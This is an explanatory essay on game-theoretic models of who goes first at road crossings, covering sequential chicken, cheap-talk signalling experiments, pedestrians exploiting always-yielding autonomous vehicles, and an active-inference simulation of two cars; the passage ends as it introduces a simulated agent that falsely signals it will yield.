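Drivers approaching a crossing usually have several chances to assert themselves or back off. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) models the approach as a series of games called sequential chicken. *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a board game. Two players approach the centre of a plus-shaped board from different arms. On each turn, both secretly choose to move one square or two, then reveal their choices and move together. They can't steer, signal or stop. Each loses a little for every turn the journey takes, and both lose a lot if they collide.

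The solution works backwards from the centre. Each pair of positions is a small game with four cells, and the payoff in each cell is the value of the positions those moves lead to. The values of the last positions give the values of the positions one turn earlier, and so on back to the start. Many of these small games have more than one equilibrium, so Fox and colleagues proposed a rule for selecting one, called meta-strategy convergence.

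A simpler version, without the board, shows what happens when both drivers follow the same strategy. On each of ten turns, each driver either presses on or eases off. If only one eases off, that driver loses 3 seconds and goes second. If both ease off, each loses 3 seconds and they are still tied. If both press on, they lose no time on that turn but are still tied. If they are tied after the tenth turn, they crash and each loses 3,000 seconds.

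Let L be a driver's expected loss from then on if the tie survives the current turn, and let q be the chance that the other driver eases off. Pressing on loses (1 − q)L on average, and easing off loses 3 + qL. These are equal when

q = 1/2 − 3/(2L).

The expected loss at the start of the turn is then (L + 3)/2. With L = 3,000 in the tenth turn, the expected loss is 1,501.5 at the start of that turn. Working backward gives about 752 at the start of the ninth turn and 5.9 at the start of the first.

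| Turn | Chance that each driver eases off | Chance that they are still tied afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 56% |
| 2 | 40% | 29% |
| 3 | 44% | 15% |
| 5 | 48% | 4% |
| 10 | just under 50% | 0.1% |

The drivers become more willing to ease off as the crash gets closer, and most encounters end within two turns. About one in 870 ends in a crash. Adding turns at the beginning would lower this rate, but not below about one in 2,900. With more turns, each driver's expected loss would approach 3 seconds, the same as always going second, as in the war of attrition.

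The risk can't be zero when both drivers use this strategy. If B were certain that A would ease off before the end, B would press on and A would always go second. Each driver can sometimes go first only if the other isn't certain to back down, so occasionally neither does. Fox and colleagues reached the same conclusion for their full model, in which drivers signal their intentions only through their positions. They suggested adding other signals to reduce the risk. An agreed rule about who goes first would remove it.

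*Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) reports that the side that a crash would hurt more yields more often, but this prediction depends heavily on which equilibrium the drivers reach. If it holds, someone in a hurry could save time by buying a heavy car, at least until everyone else did the same. The random equilibrium of the crossing table gives a different result. If B's loss in a crash rises from 30 seconds to 300, A's chance of going must fall from 18% to 2% to keep B indifferent, while B's chance stays the same. A heavy car therefore helps its driver only if both sides treat its weight as a reason for the other to yield.

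### Testing the model on people

Camara and colleagues tried the board game on eight pairs of people. Each pair played three games while imagining they were commuting to work, then three for chocolate. In the chocolate games, whoever crossed first got two pieces and the other player got one, but neither got any if they collided. The players behaved as though they cared about time and hardly at all about crashing, and they collided more often when playing for chocolate. They may simply have been trying to win, as people do in a board game. The experiment mainly demonstrated how to estimate the model's payoffs from behaviour.

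In later experiments, which Camara and Fox review, pairs of people walked towards each other while a laser scanner tracked them. Only 11% of their actions departed from the best-fitting version of the model, but in that version a collision was only as bad as losing 3 seconds. People seemed to fear a collision far more when they wore a headset and crossed in front of a virtual car. The estimates from that experiment implied that almost no saving of time would have been worth a collision.

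Soni and Fox (2026) were the first to test the model with a real vehicle, in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*. Twenty-seven people each made 20 crossings in front of a small self-driving car carrying a safety operator. The car moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, so the walkers had to take very small steps to match its speed. Whenever the car and a walker were on course to meet, the car used the model to decide whether to keep its speed or halve it.

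The walkers became more likely to yield as they approached the meeting point, and the model fitted their behaviour well between 4 metres and 1 metre away. It fitted less well below 1 metre, where it predicted that they would yield about half the time but almost all of them did. The best fit again treated a collision as equivalent to a 3-second delay. Soni and Fox suggest that people weren't afraid of such a slow car with a human ready to stop it, and may have been avoiding the discomfort of getting too close. The operator made three emergency stops, and each time the pedestrian later admitted to testing the operator on purpose.

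Pedestrians went first in 57% of the conflicts, but this doesn't show that they had an advantage, because the experimenter adjusted the car's starting point to produce as many close contests as possible. After each crossing, the car started closer if the pedestrian had won and further away if the pedestrian had lost. The car's program also set the penalty for a collision at 100 seconds, far more than the pedestrians' behaviour implied. Because the program and the pedestrians weighted collisions differently, the experiment is better evidence about when people back off than about the strategy a car should use.

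### Vehicles that always stop

If a vehicle can't assert itself at all and pedestrians know that it will always yield, their best choice is always to go, and each one who does delays the vehicle. On a busy street, it may hardly move. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

Camara and colleagues describe a self-driving minibus that ran for several weeks in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. Once local people learned that it stopped for anything in its way, pedestrians and drivers regularly pushed in front of it. Some pedestrians did this just for fun, while its passengers were trying to get to work.

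In 2018, the planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball analysed encounters between pedestrians and automated vehicles as a game of chicken. His model suggests that pedestrians will take advantage of the vehicles' caution. Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* argues that a good way to win at chicken is to prefer death to losing, and that an automated vehicle can't behave like that. Pedestrians know that it won't be drunk or distracted and will obey the law, so they can cross "with impunity" if they leave it enough room to brake.

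Knowing how drivers behave already helps people cross ordinary traffic. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* observes that residents of Rome cross busy streets calmly, while tourists hesitate and then dash. The behavior of a vehicle that always stops would be much easier to learn than that of Roman drivers.

In theory, a vehicle would rarely have to refuse to stop. Let C be the number of seconds a pedestrian loses if both go, and keep the crossing table's other figures. The pedestrian should yield if the vehicle's chance of going is more than

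6/(C + 3).

If being hit is as bad as losing three million seconds, a one-in-500,000 chance of it is enough to deter a pedestrian. But no pedestrian could tell from experience whether a vehicle fails to yield once in 500,000 encounters or never. The threat would work only if people heard about it and believed it, and then the vehicle would eventually have to hit someone.

Camara and Fox call this clearly unethical, and note that a court might treat a death caused by such a program as premeditated. They suggest replacing the collision with something milder and more frequent, such as sounding the horn, spraying water, or coming close enough to make a pedestrian uncomfortable. According to the formula, if the discomfort is as bad as losing 10 seconds, the vehicle has to press on 46% of the time. If it is no worse than losing 3 seconds, the pedestrian has no reason to wait even if the vehicle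 always presses on.

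## Breaking the tie by signalling that one will yield

A driver can also end a standoff by giving way and making sure the other driver knows it. If A waits without signalling, B may wait too, and each loses 6 seconds. If A flashes the headlights or waves, B can set off at once and A loses only 3. But A gives up nothing by waving and can still go first afterwards, so B needs some reason to believe the wave.

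### What a free message is worth

Economists call messages like this cheap talk. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines the term as messages that are free to send, bind nobody and can't be checked, but may still change what the listener believes.

Cheap talk can always fail. If B ignores every message, A may as well send meaningless ones, and if A's messages are meaningless, B is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin accept that it always exists but doubt that people who share a language often end up in it. A listener normally starts from the usual meaning of the words and then asks why the speaker would want them believed. (The usual meaning can itself mislead a stranger. As they point out, the modern Greek for "yes" is "ne".)

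They propose two tests for a message about what the speaker will do. The message is self-committing if, once the listener believes it, the speaker does best by carrying it out. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true but not when it is false.

At the crossing, "I will go" and "I will yield" are both self-committing. If B believes that A will go, B yields, and A does best by going. If B believes that A will yield, B goes, and A loses only 3 seconds by yielding but would lose 30 by going too. For the other test, the table below gives A's result for each combination of A's plan and B's belief. The last two columns do the same for chicken, using the points from Aumann's example.

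| A's real plan | Crossing, B expects A to go | Crossing, B expects A to yield | Chicken, B expects A to go | Chicken, B expects A to yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | loses 0 seconds | loses 30 seconds | gets 7 points | gets 0 points |
| Yield | loses 6 seconds | loses 3 seconds | gets 6 points | gets 2 points |

At the crossing, whether A plans to go or yield, A does better when B believes the truth, so both messages are self-signalling. In chicken, A always does better if B expects A to go. Even a player who means to swerve would like to say "I will go", so B has good reason to doubt that message.

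This partly explains why the players studied by Reed and colleagues responded strongly to messages in Leader but not detectably in chicken. In chicken, a threat to drive on could be a bluff, so ignoring it makes sense. Why they also ignored a promise to swerve is harder to explain, because a player who broke that promise would risk crashing into an opponent who had believed it.

Even a selfish driver can gain by offering to yield at the crossing, because going second is better than choosing at random. This is true in every game of Leader. In the random equilibrium, a player does no better than by always yielding, and a player who always yields will sometimes meet another who yields too, which is worse than yielding alone. In chicken, going second is worse than choosing at random, so a driver doesn't gain by promising to swerve.

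### When both drivers speak

Each driver would still rather say "I will go", because a driver who is believed loses nothing. But if both say it, neither learns who should wait. Farrell and Rabin compare the result to two people on a pavement who keep stepping to the same side. Two simultaneous offers to yield don't settle who should wait either.

Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, analysed how much talking can help when both sides talk. His players are firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, describes the model's assumptions. Nothing distinguishes the players' roles, so both follow the same strategy. In each round they announce their plans simultaneously. As soon as one says Go and the other says Yield, they do what they said. They ignore any other pair of announcements,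 and if they run out of rounds, they choose at random, as they would have without talking.

To apply this to the crossing, let L be each driver's expected loss if the announcements cancel, and let m be the chance that the other driver says "I will go". A driver who says "I will go" loses mL on average, and one who says "I will yield" loses 3m + (1 − m)L. These are equal when

m = L/(2L − 3).

With a single round, L is the 5.45 seconds that drivers lose without talking. That makes m about 69%, and the expected loss at the start of the round is mL, or 3.76 seconds. Using 3.76 as the new L gives the figures for two rounds, and repeating this step gives the figures for more.

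| Rounds of talk | Chance that each driver opens with "I will go" | Chance that exactly one goes | Average loss per driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 5.45 seconds |
| 1 | 69% | 60% | 3.76 seconds |
| 2 | 83% | 71% | 3.13 seconds |
| 3 | 96% | 73% | 3.01 seconds |
| One round, only one driver speaks | 100% | 100% | 1.5 seconds |

One round of talk doubles the chance that exactly one driver goes. Later rounds add little, because drivers who know they will get another chance insist more stubbornly in the first round. However many rounds there are, exactly one driver goes in only about 73% of encounters, and the average loss never drops below 3 seconds. Farrell proved that such talk can't produce complete coordination if the players' interests conflict even slightly. Rabin later found that, with enough rounds, each player can expect at least what they would get in the other's favourite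 equilibrium (at the crossing, a loss of 3 seconds), because they can always give up and say "You choose."

The drivers' conflict of interest is a bigger problem than a shortage of time. If each said "I will go" half the time, exactly one driver would go in 91% of encounters after three rounds, with an average loss of 2 seconds. But each would be tempted to say "I will go" more often, because in any round a driver who said it would lose 1.5 seconds less on average than one who said "I will yield".

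Farrell and Rabin mention a method that works every time and favours neither player. Each player says "odd" or "even" at the same moment, and they play one equilibrium if the words match and the other if they differ. At a crossing, the driver from the south could go first if the words match, and the other driver if they differ. Farrell and Rabin don't expect people to come up with this method. They think each player will usually argue for the outcome they prefer.

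### One speaker or two

Experimenters have tested these ideas with the Battle of the Sexes. In Farrell and Rabin's version, Pat and Chris want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a prize fight. Each gets 2 points if both go to that person's favourite, 1 if both go to the other's, and nothing if they spend the evening apart. Insisting on one's own favourite is like going at the crossing, and giving in is like yielding. The main difference from the crossing is that two people who both insist do no worse than two who both give in.

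In *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989) had people play a symmetric version of the game under four conditions: no messages, one player announcing a planned choice, both players announcing at once in a single round, and both announcing at once in each of three rounds. Players did not have to keep to their announcements. Crawford reports how often pairs coordinated, drawing on this experiment and two later ones by the same researchers.

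| Messages | Pairs that coordinated |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| Both players, one round | 55% |
| Both players, three rounds | 63% |
| One player | 95% |

Players who tossed coins would have coordinated half the time. People without messages did slightly worse than that, and people who had one round of two-way talk did only slightly better. When only one player could speak, nearly every pair coordinated, almost always on the outcome the speaker preferred. Crawford considers the results very close to what Farrell's analysis predicts.

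When players need to take different roles, one speaker does better than two because having the sole right to speak already sets one player apart. Two speakers do better when the players don't need different roles. In a stag hunt, two hunters do best by going after a stag together, but a hunter who tries it alone catches nothing, so each needs reassurance that the other will join. Crawford reports that pairs coordinated on the better outcome 90% of the time when both spoke, 53% when one did and almost never when neither did. Drivers may need messages both to settle who goes first and to reassure each other. One driver's offer to yield decides the order, and the other driver can nod to show that they have seen it.

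A third party can also send the message. In an experiment by John Van Huyck and colleagues, which Crawford describes, players heard a public suggestion that they were free to ignore. When it pointed to one of several equally good outcomes that treated the players equally, 98% followed it successfully, compared with 40% who coordinated without a suggestion. When it favoured one player, 16% followed it successfully. Those players could choose an equal outcome instead, which drivers at a crossing can't, so drivers might follow an unequal suggestion more often.

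Sometimes which driver should go first depends on something only one of them knows, such as whether they are late for work. In *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*, Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025) studied a Battle of the Sexes game with this kind of private information. Each player got 1 if both chose that player's favourite outcome, and either 0.65 or 0.9 if both chose the other's favourite. Each player knew only their own value for the other's favourite. Before playing, one player or both could report this value, truthfully or not.

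In theory, a lone speaker should always report the low value, claiming that it would lose a lot by yielding, so the listener should learn nothing. In practice, about 80% of reports were true, and players earned the most with one speaker, less with two and the least with none. Many speakers admitted that they wouldn't lose much by yielding, and their partners believed them. Two honest speakers can still get stuck if they report the same value, because their reports then give no reason for one to yield rather than the other. The theory predicts that they fail to coordinate about half the time in that case.

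### Promises in chicken

Messages have had much less effect in chicken. In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, Duffy and Feltovich (2000) had students play ten rounds, each with a different partner. Each player got 70 points if both yielded and 40 if both went. If only one went, that player got 80 and the other got 50. Each point was worth a 1% chance of winning a dollar. From the second round on, the computer randomly picked one player in each pair to tell the other what they planned to do.

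Exactly one player went in 53.2% of pairs with messages and 47.5% without, a small but statistically significant difference. Senders kept 62% of their promises to yield, but went after only 43% of their announcements that they would go. Listeners yielded after 62% of promises to yield and only 30% of announcements that the sender would go, whereas the equilibria require them to do the opposite of what the sender announces. Many seem to have been returning a favour or standing up to a bully, though with only four groups of players, the difference between these two rates of yielding wasn't statistically significant.

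The stakes were also small. Given how often senders kept their word, a listener's choice changed their expected score by less than 3 points out of about 60, and the worst outcome was only 10 points below being the only one to yield. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about drivers who fear a collision, but it does show how much less effect promises have when the speaker's interests give listeners reason to doubt them.

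*Cheap talk in the game of chicken*, a master's thesis from Massey University in New Zealand, found that letting players send messages did not significantly increase equilibrium outcomes among 180 people. When only one player spoke, that player used the message to take charge. When both spoke, they became more cooperative. Both players yielding is a fairly good result in chicken, but at a crossing it would leave both drivers waiting.

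Duffy and Feltovich also tried showing players what their partner had done in the previous round, against someone else. This predicted the partner's next choice 67% of the time, compared with 54% for messages. Players who saw their partner's previous choice earned more than those with no information, but mainly because more of them yielded. Only 44% of pairs had exactly one player go.

### How drivers show that they will wait

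Drivers rarely rely on explicit signals alone. Strelau, Imbsweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation Behavior of Drivers at Inner City Deadlock-Situations*, report on a T-junction and a narrow passage in Karlsruhe, Germany, which observers watched for five hours each. In 33 encounters at the T-junction, they counted 71 implicit signals, such as braking or keeping up speed, and 32 explicit ones. Most of the explicit signals were turn indicators, which show where a car is heading but not who should go first. Explicit signals also played a minor part at the narrow passage, where flashing the headlights was the most common one. The observers may have missed some gestures, which are hard to see from the roadside.

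Imbsweiler and colleagues then tested whether these behaviours work as signals. On a closed training area, 22 people drove towards a narrow passage while an instructed driver approached from the other end. The researchers called this driver's behaviour defensive if it was meant to let the participant go first, and offensive if the driver meant to go first where possible.

| What the oncoming car did | Type | Participant drove first |
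|---|---|---|
| Stopped clearly | Defensive | 83% |
| Braked to 15 km/h and flashed its headlights | Defensive | 83% |
| Stopped clearly and flashed its headlights | Defensive | 75% |
| Kept its speed | Offensive | 31% |
| Accelerated | Offensive | 35% |
| Braked to 15 km/h and kept coming | Offensive | 9% |

Flashing doesn't seem to have added anything once the car had clearly stopped, but it may matter more when the car's movement is ambiguous. When an oncoming car slowed to 15 kilometres an hour, participants went first 83% of the time if the driver flashed and 9% if the driver didn't. The flash can't explain the whole difference, because the driver who flashed then stopped, while the other kept coming. Still, participants felt safest with the car that braked and flashed, and least safe with the one that slowed down and kept coming. All but one of the participants were men, and their average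 age was 24, so other drivers might respond differently.

A car's position across the road can also show what its driver intends. *That's a bit of a tight squeeze!*, by Youssef, Waterson and Plant, reviews simulator experiments by Michael Rettenmaier and colleagues. Drivers in these experiments assumed that an oncoming car was giving way if it pulled in to the side and coming through if it stayed in the middle. Encounters were safer and quicker when cars moved sideways as well as changing speed. People are poor at judging how fast an oncoming car is closing, and a sideways movement is easier to see. Pulling in is also part of giving way, so a driver who does it has already begun to yield.

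Youssef and colleagues cite an observational study in which the drivers who went through a narrow passage second had typically been the first to communicate. An offer to yield settles the order more easily than a claim to priority, because the other driver has no reason to dispute the offer.

An automated car may have nobody at the wheel to wave, so engineers have designed external displays that show other road users whether the car will wait. Rettenmaier and colleagues have also studied these displays for narrow passages. Youssef and colleagues report that drivers in such research tend to prefer explicit signals, even though they mostly use movement themselves. A display could also be more trustworthy than a wave if its designers connect it to the program that controls the brakes, so that the car can't move while the display signals that it will wait. The signal would then commit the car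 to waiting, unless the system failed.

### Missed, false and simultaneous signals

Bitar (2026) treats signals between drivers as cheap talk and asks when a driver might gain by hiding an intention. The paper notes that signals on a real road may be obscured, ignored or misunderstood. These failures matter more for some messages than for others.

| Message | If the other driver misses it | If it is false |
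|---|---|---|
| "I will go" | Both may go, losing 30 seconds each | Both yield, losing 6 seconds each |
| "I will yield" | Both may wait, losing 6 seconds each | Both go, losing 30 seconds each |

An offer to yield is therefore safe even if the other driver misses it, as long as the driver who made it keeps the promise. A driver who claims priority needs the other driver to notice, but can safely give way after all. This is a reason to prefer offers to claims in fog or heavy rain, when signals are easy to miss.

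B should accept an offer to yield only if the chance that A will go anyway is below the equilibrium figure of 18%. The students in the chicken experiment broke 38% of their promises to yield, more than twice that limit. A display that wrongly offered to wait once in every hundred encounters would meet the 18% limit, but not the one-in-500 limit that applies when a crash is as bad as losing 3,000 seconds. Drivers who feared such a crash and knew the display's record should ignore its offers.

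B can often check the signal against the car's movement. In an experiment by Strelau and colleagues, people judged whether an approaching car would turn. They were usually right even though its indicator was sometimes wrong, and they did better with videos than with still pictures. But Duffy and Feltovich, in *Words, Deeds and Lies*, found that players got better results when a partner's message and past behaviour agreed, and worse results when they conflicted. A driver who waves someone across while still rolling forward sends conflicting signals too, and would do better to stop before waving.

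When both drivers offer to yield, both may go on waiting. Strelau and colleagues warn that an automated car that always stops would cause a standstill whenever it met a driver who wanted to give way. Goodwill alone doesn't prevent this. In *Natural-Language "Cheap Talk" Enables Coordination on a Social-Dilemma Game*, Jeffreys studied a game that players could win only if one acted boldly and the other gave way. Players who could talk coordinated efficiently, while those who could only make eye contact, like drivers behind their windscreens, were generous but coordinated poorly.

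Two offers can also cause a crash, because each driver may see the other's flash, accept it and go. Farrell's players avoid this because they hear both announcements before acting and ignore them if they are incompatible. Drivers may not have time to do the same. Suppose each flashes at a random moment during the first 5 seconds and takes 1 second to notice the other's flash. The two flashes then cross in 36% of encounters. Spreading them over 10 seconds lowers this to 19% but lengthens the wait. Drivers can avoid the danger if both treat crossed offers as cancelled and try again.

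A rule about who signals first removes most of the problem. The driver who arrived second could make the offer to yield. Mistakes about arrival order are much less serious under this rule than when arrival order directly decides who goes first. In a dead heat, if the drivers judge the order independently, both will think they arrived second a quarter of the time. Both then offer to yield, notice that they have done so, and lose a few seconds. Under "first come, first go", both would think they were first just as often, and both would drive into the crossing.

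The rule must also specify what the speaker may say. If the speaker can choose either message, both drivers want to be the speaker, as the one-way experiments suggest. But if the only message allowed is an offer to yield, each driver would rather wait for the other to speak, and the standoff becomes a war of attrition over who offers first. Farrell and Rabin conclude that when nobody clearly controls the conversation, a rigid social convention may serve the players better than talk.

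A also needs a safe way to withdraw the offer. If A flashes and B doesn't move, A can't tell whether B missed the flash, declined it or is about to accept. Setting off at normal speed would be dangerous, because B might be setting off too. A can instead wait a few seconds and then creep forward, which shows B that the offer is withdrawn while both can still stop.

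## A simulation in which both drivers claim priority

Drivers on a real road can use movement, rules and signals at once, which makes it hard to tell what each contributes. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving space-sharing conflicts in road user interactions through uncertainty reduction*, built a computer model in which they could switch the rules and the signals on and off separately. The researchers work at Delft University of Technology and at Waymo, which develops automated vehicles. In their simulations, two drivers sometimes reach a crossing each sure of having priority, and sometimes each sure that the other has it. The paper describes examples of both cases moment by moment.

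### Active inference

The model is based on active inference, a theory from computational neuroscience that explains behaviour as a way of keeping surprise low. An agent expects the observations that suit the kind of creature it is, and it acts to get them. Surprise here means a departure from those expectations. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström et al., 2026) gives the example of a fish, which expects and prefers to feel water around it. A driver expects to make steady progress without hitting anything, so a plan that leads to a crash counts as surprising even if the driver can see the crash coming.

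The agent compares plans by their expected free energy, G, and chooses the plan with the lowest. At each step of a plan,

G = −(pragmatic value + epistemic value),

and the plan's total is the sum over its steps. Pragmatic value is higher the better the expected observations match the agent's preferences, such as holding a comfortable speed and avoiding collisions. Epistemic value is higher the more uncertainty those observations are likely to remove. Checking the mirror before changing lanes has epistemic value, although it doesn't bring the car any closer to its destination.

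Each agent prefers not to slow down, but is indifferent between crossing first and second if it never has to brake. It predicts where the other car is likely to go and plans around that. Unlike the players in sequential chicken, it doesn't work out how the other agent would respond to each of its moves.

At every time step, each agent runs through the same loop:

1. It observes the other car, with some error, and updates its beliefs. These take the form of a large set of samples, each a possible state of the scene.
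2. It moves every sample forward in time, assuming that the other car will carry on roughly as it is doing now, with random variation. Samples in which the other car breaks a traffic rule get less weight.
3. It checks how far its current plan now falls short of the best outcome it could hope for, and adds the shortfall to a running total of surprise.
4. If the total is below a threshold, it keeps the plan and adds one more action to the end. If the total has reached the threshold, it searches for a completely new plan.
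5. It carries out the first action of the plan and starts again.

The search in step 4 tries random sequences of actions and concentrates on the more promising ones, so two agents in mirror-image positions rarely brake in exactly the same way. Without this randomness and the noise in their beliefs, the proof about identical robots on a bridge would apply to them.

### How the rules and signals work

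Each rule affects both what an agent does and what it expects. The agent applies a heavy penalty to the pragmatic value of any plan in which it breaks the rule itself. It also gives predictions in which the other car breaks the rule only a fiftieth of their normal weight. The agent stops trusting the other car to comply once that car is clearly on course to break the rule, because nearly all the predictions then receive the same reduction and it no longer makes any difference.

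The stop sign requires a car to slow to less than 1 kilometre an hour somewhere in the 15.5 metres before the crossing. The priority rule, which the researchers call "first come, first go", gives priority to the car closer to the crossing. As an agent approaches, it updates its belief about which car has priority at every step, until it completes its stop and the belief becomes fixed. An agent that believes it has priority then expects the other car to stay out of its way, while one that believes the other car has priority is penalised for entering first.

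Agents can also send a prompt, to ask whether the other driver will yield, or a yield signal. The model does not specify what these signals look like, but a driver might prompt by seeking eye contact and signal yielding with a wave. Each signal carries a small penalty of 0.125, which represents the effort of making it.

A prompt is worth sending if it would remove enough uncertainty. If the agent believes that the other will signal to yield with probability p, the net value of asking is approximately

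−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) − 0.125.

The net value of asking is highest when p is 1/2, at about 0.57, and it stays positive unless the agent is at least 97% sure of the answer. At a stop sign, the penalty for signalling is ten times as large until the agent has stopped. That penalty of 1.25 is more than 0.69, the most an answer can be worth, so the agents have no reason to ask while they are still braking.

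An agent that receives a prompt and expects to go second incurs a penalty of 10,000 if it doesn't signal that it will yield. It incurs the same penalty if it offers to yield when it thinks it is first. The model makes its agents honest and makes them trust each other, so the question of whether to believe cheap talk hardly arises. An agent that is sure it has seen a yield signal gives a fiftieth of the normal weight to predictions in which the other car goes first. It may also ignore the priority rule.

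### Four versions of the same crossing

In every run, both cars approached at 10 metres per second. A started 65 metres from the middle of the crossing, with a lead over B of 0, 1.5, 3, 5, 15 or 25 metres. Schumann and colleagues ran each starting position 50 times in each version of the model, for a total of 1,200 runs.

| Version | Deadlocks with equal starts | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Movement only | about 48% | The leader always went first with a lead of 5 metres or more |
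| Rules | 20% | With large leads, some deadlocks, and sometimes B went first |
| Signals | 0% | No deadlocks at all, though the leader sometimes yielded in close starts |
| Rules and signals | 0% | A few deadlocks remained |

Each figure comes from only 50 runs, so the 48% is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way, and a true deadlock rate of up to 7% could have produced no deadlocks. The drop from 48% to 20% is still too large to attribute to chance.

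A lead of 5 metres is only half a second at this speed, so movement alone settled most encounters in which one car was noticeably ahead. In one such run, both agents at first predicted a collision. B, the trailing car, predicted a serious risk sooner, because A might slow down and B might then hit it. A predicted less risk, because B could only catch up by breaking the speed limit, which A rated as unlikely. B began to brake at 3.8 seconds, A detected this at 4.4 seconds, and A drove through without slowing down.

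When the cars started level, the result depended on small random differences in how they braked. In one run, A braked slightly harder than B. B became confident enough to go, and A then slowed further, which confirmed B's choice. In another run, the two braked almost identically, and both had stopped by 8.6 seconds. Neither then moved, because each thought the other might pull out at any moment. The agents had no pride at stake and no wish to win, so a deadlock can occur without rivalry.

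### How the rules helped and hurt

The rules helped when the cars were level, partly because the stop sign made both brake harder and for longer, which gave small random differences more time to grow. The priority rule then let an agent act on a smaller lead than it otherwise would have. In one run, A came to a complete stop slightly ahead of B and set off because it expected B to stop too and then respect A's priority. Expecting B to obey the sign also reduced the weight of the predicted collision risk while the cars were braking, to about a third of its weight in a similar run without rules.

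With large leads, the rules made things worse. With movement alone, the leader had gone first every time, but under the rules some of these encounters ended in deadlock, and in others B went first despite starting well behind. This can happen because the stopping stretch is 15.5 metres long. A cautious leader can stop near its beginning, while a car that started far behind brakes late and stops near the end, closer to the crossing.

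In the example that Schumann and colleagues describe, this led both drivers to claim priority. A stopped first, while it was still in the lead, and concluded that it had priority. B braked late and hard, was ahead by the time it stopped, and concluded the same. B then set off. A soon no longer expected B to obey the rule, and braked at 11 seconds. Such encounters could be dangerous, but collisions occurred in only 0.8% of the simulations.

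This can happen without either agent misjudging anything. Each car was the closer one when it stopped, so both agents applied the same rule correctly, but at different moments. The model then kept both answers fixed. A rule that favoured whichever car stopped first would have given priority to A.

Timing of this kind can't produce a mutual deferral unless at least one agent misjudges the positions. If the first car to stop is behind, the other car is already ahead and still rolling forward, so it will be ahead when it stops and will claim priority. Schumann and colleagues attribute the mutual deferral in their example to a lag in perception. In the noisy-arrival model, where both drivers judge the same lead at the same time, mutual claims and mutual deferrals are equally common.

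### A claim that cleared and a deferral that didn't

Three of the runs that the paper describes show agents that disagree about priority after starting level.

| What each agent believed | When they stopped | Yield signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both claimed priority | B at 10.0 seconds, A at 11.0 | Available, but neither used it | B gave way and A went first |
| Both deferred | B at 10.8 seconds, A at 11.4 | Not available | Standstill |
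| Both deferred | A at 10.0 seconds, B about 2 seconds later | B signalled that it would yield | A went first |

In this simulation, each agent planned to accelerate as soon as it had stopped. Neither considered offering to yield, since each thought it was first. At 11.6 seconds, B realised that the two plans would lead to a collision and gave way. A was quicker to assert its priority and went through, even though B had stopped a second earlier.

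When both agents deferred without signals, each expected the other to go and waited, so neither moved. The program makes a car look for a new plan once it has stood still long enough, but this did not help because moving still seemed too risky.

The difference comes from what each belief leads the agents to do and what they can learn from it. An agent that claims priority thinks the other car is unlikely to enter the crossing, so it sets off. If both agents claim priority, both cars start moving, and each agent sees evidence that its expectation was wrong. Because of the noise in the model, this evidence can't affect both agents identically at the same moment. One brakes first, which shows the other that the way is clear.

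An agent that defers gets no such test. It gives full weight to predictions in which the other car pulls out, since that car would be entitled to do so, and it incurs a penalty for entering first. It therefore stays put, as does the other agent for the same reasons. While both cars are stationary, the agents get almost no new information. A person who had waited ten seconds would probably start to suspect that the other driver was waiting too. These agents can't draw that conclusion, because they fixed their views of priority when they stopped. The standstill therefore results partly from how the researchers wrote the rule.

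A yield signal can resolve a mutual deferral. In the third run, A prompted B, and B, which already thought that A had priority, signalled that it would yield. A could then largely rule out B pulling out, and it no longer incurred a penalty for going ahead of a car with priority. The signal removed both obstacles without correcting A's mistake about the priority rule.

In the simulation, both cars had stopped short of the contested space and were only starting to move, so B could give way just by braking, and lost only time by doing so. Mutual claims are usually harder to undo on a one-lane bridge, where one car has to reverse. The simulated agents also drop a plan once it seems likely enough to cause a crash, so they don't hold out as drivers do in a war of attrition.

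The paper doesn't report how often the cars got through when both drivers claimed priority, or how often they came to a standstill when both deferred. Its runs show how each result can come about, but not that either is typical. The late-braking example also ended with one car giving way, but the researchers saw a risk of collisions in this sort of encounter.

### Why signals worked better without the rules

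It may seem odd that signals alone removed every deadlock, while signals combined with rules left a few. One likely reason is that an agent without a priority rule never fixes its view of who is ahead. It compares the two cars' estimated arrival times at every step. With a lead of s seconds, it puts the probability that it is first at

1/(1 + e^(−3s)).

This is 50% in an exact tie, 82% with a lead of half a second and 95% with a lead of one second. When the cars are nearly level, noise determines whether an agent sees itself as first or second, and therefore whether it offers to yield. If neither agent offers at one step, one may offer a moment later. The agents are in effect flipping coins until their results differ, much like the philosophers in Lehmann and Rabin's algorithm.

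In the signalling example, cars A and B started level, began to brake at 3.4 seconds and prompted each other, but neither fully noticed the other's prompt. B's uncertainty built up again, and at 4.6 seconds it decided to prompt A a second time. A, which by then estimated that it was slightly behind, first signalled at 5.2 seconds that it would yield. It wavered, then signalled continuously from 6 seconds. B accelerated and crossed.

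With the rules switched on, an agent that has stopped and claimed priority will not offer to yield, however the encounter develops. The rules also made many signals unnecessary. In one run, A started 3 metres ahead, planned to go first, and asked B whether it would yield. B didn't answer, and A went anyway because it was confident of its priority. Schumann and colleagues suggest that drivers seldom use explicit signals in real traffic because movement or a rule usually settles the order, and a signal is worth the effort only when both have failed. Observers at the junctions in Karlsruhe also saw drivers rely mainly on movement, though this doesn't show that the model's explanation is correct.

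### A false offer to yield

The agents in these runs were honest and paid attention. Schumann and colleagues also tested a dishonest agent by programming B to signal that it would yield while driving on at a constant speed. They gave A a lead of between 0 and 10 metres.

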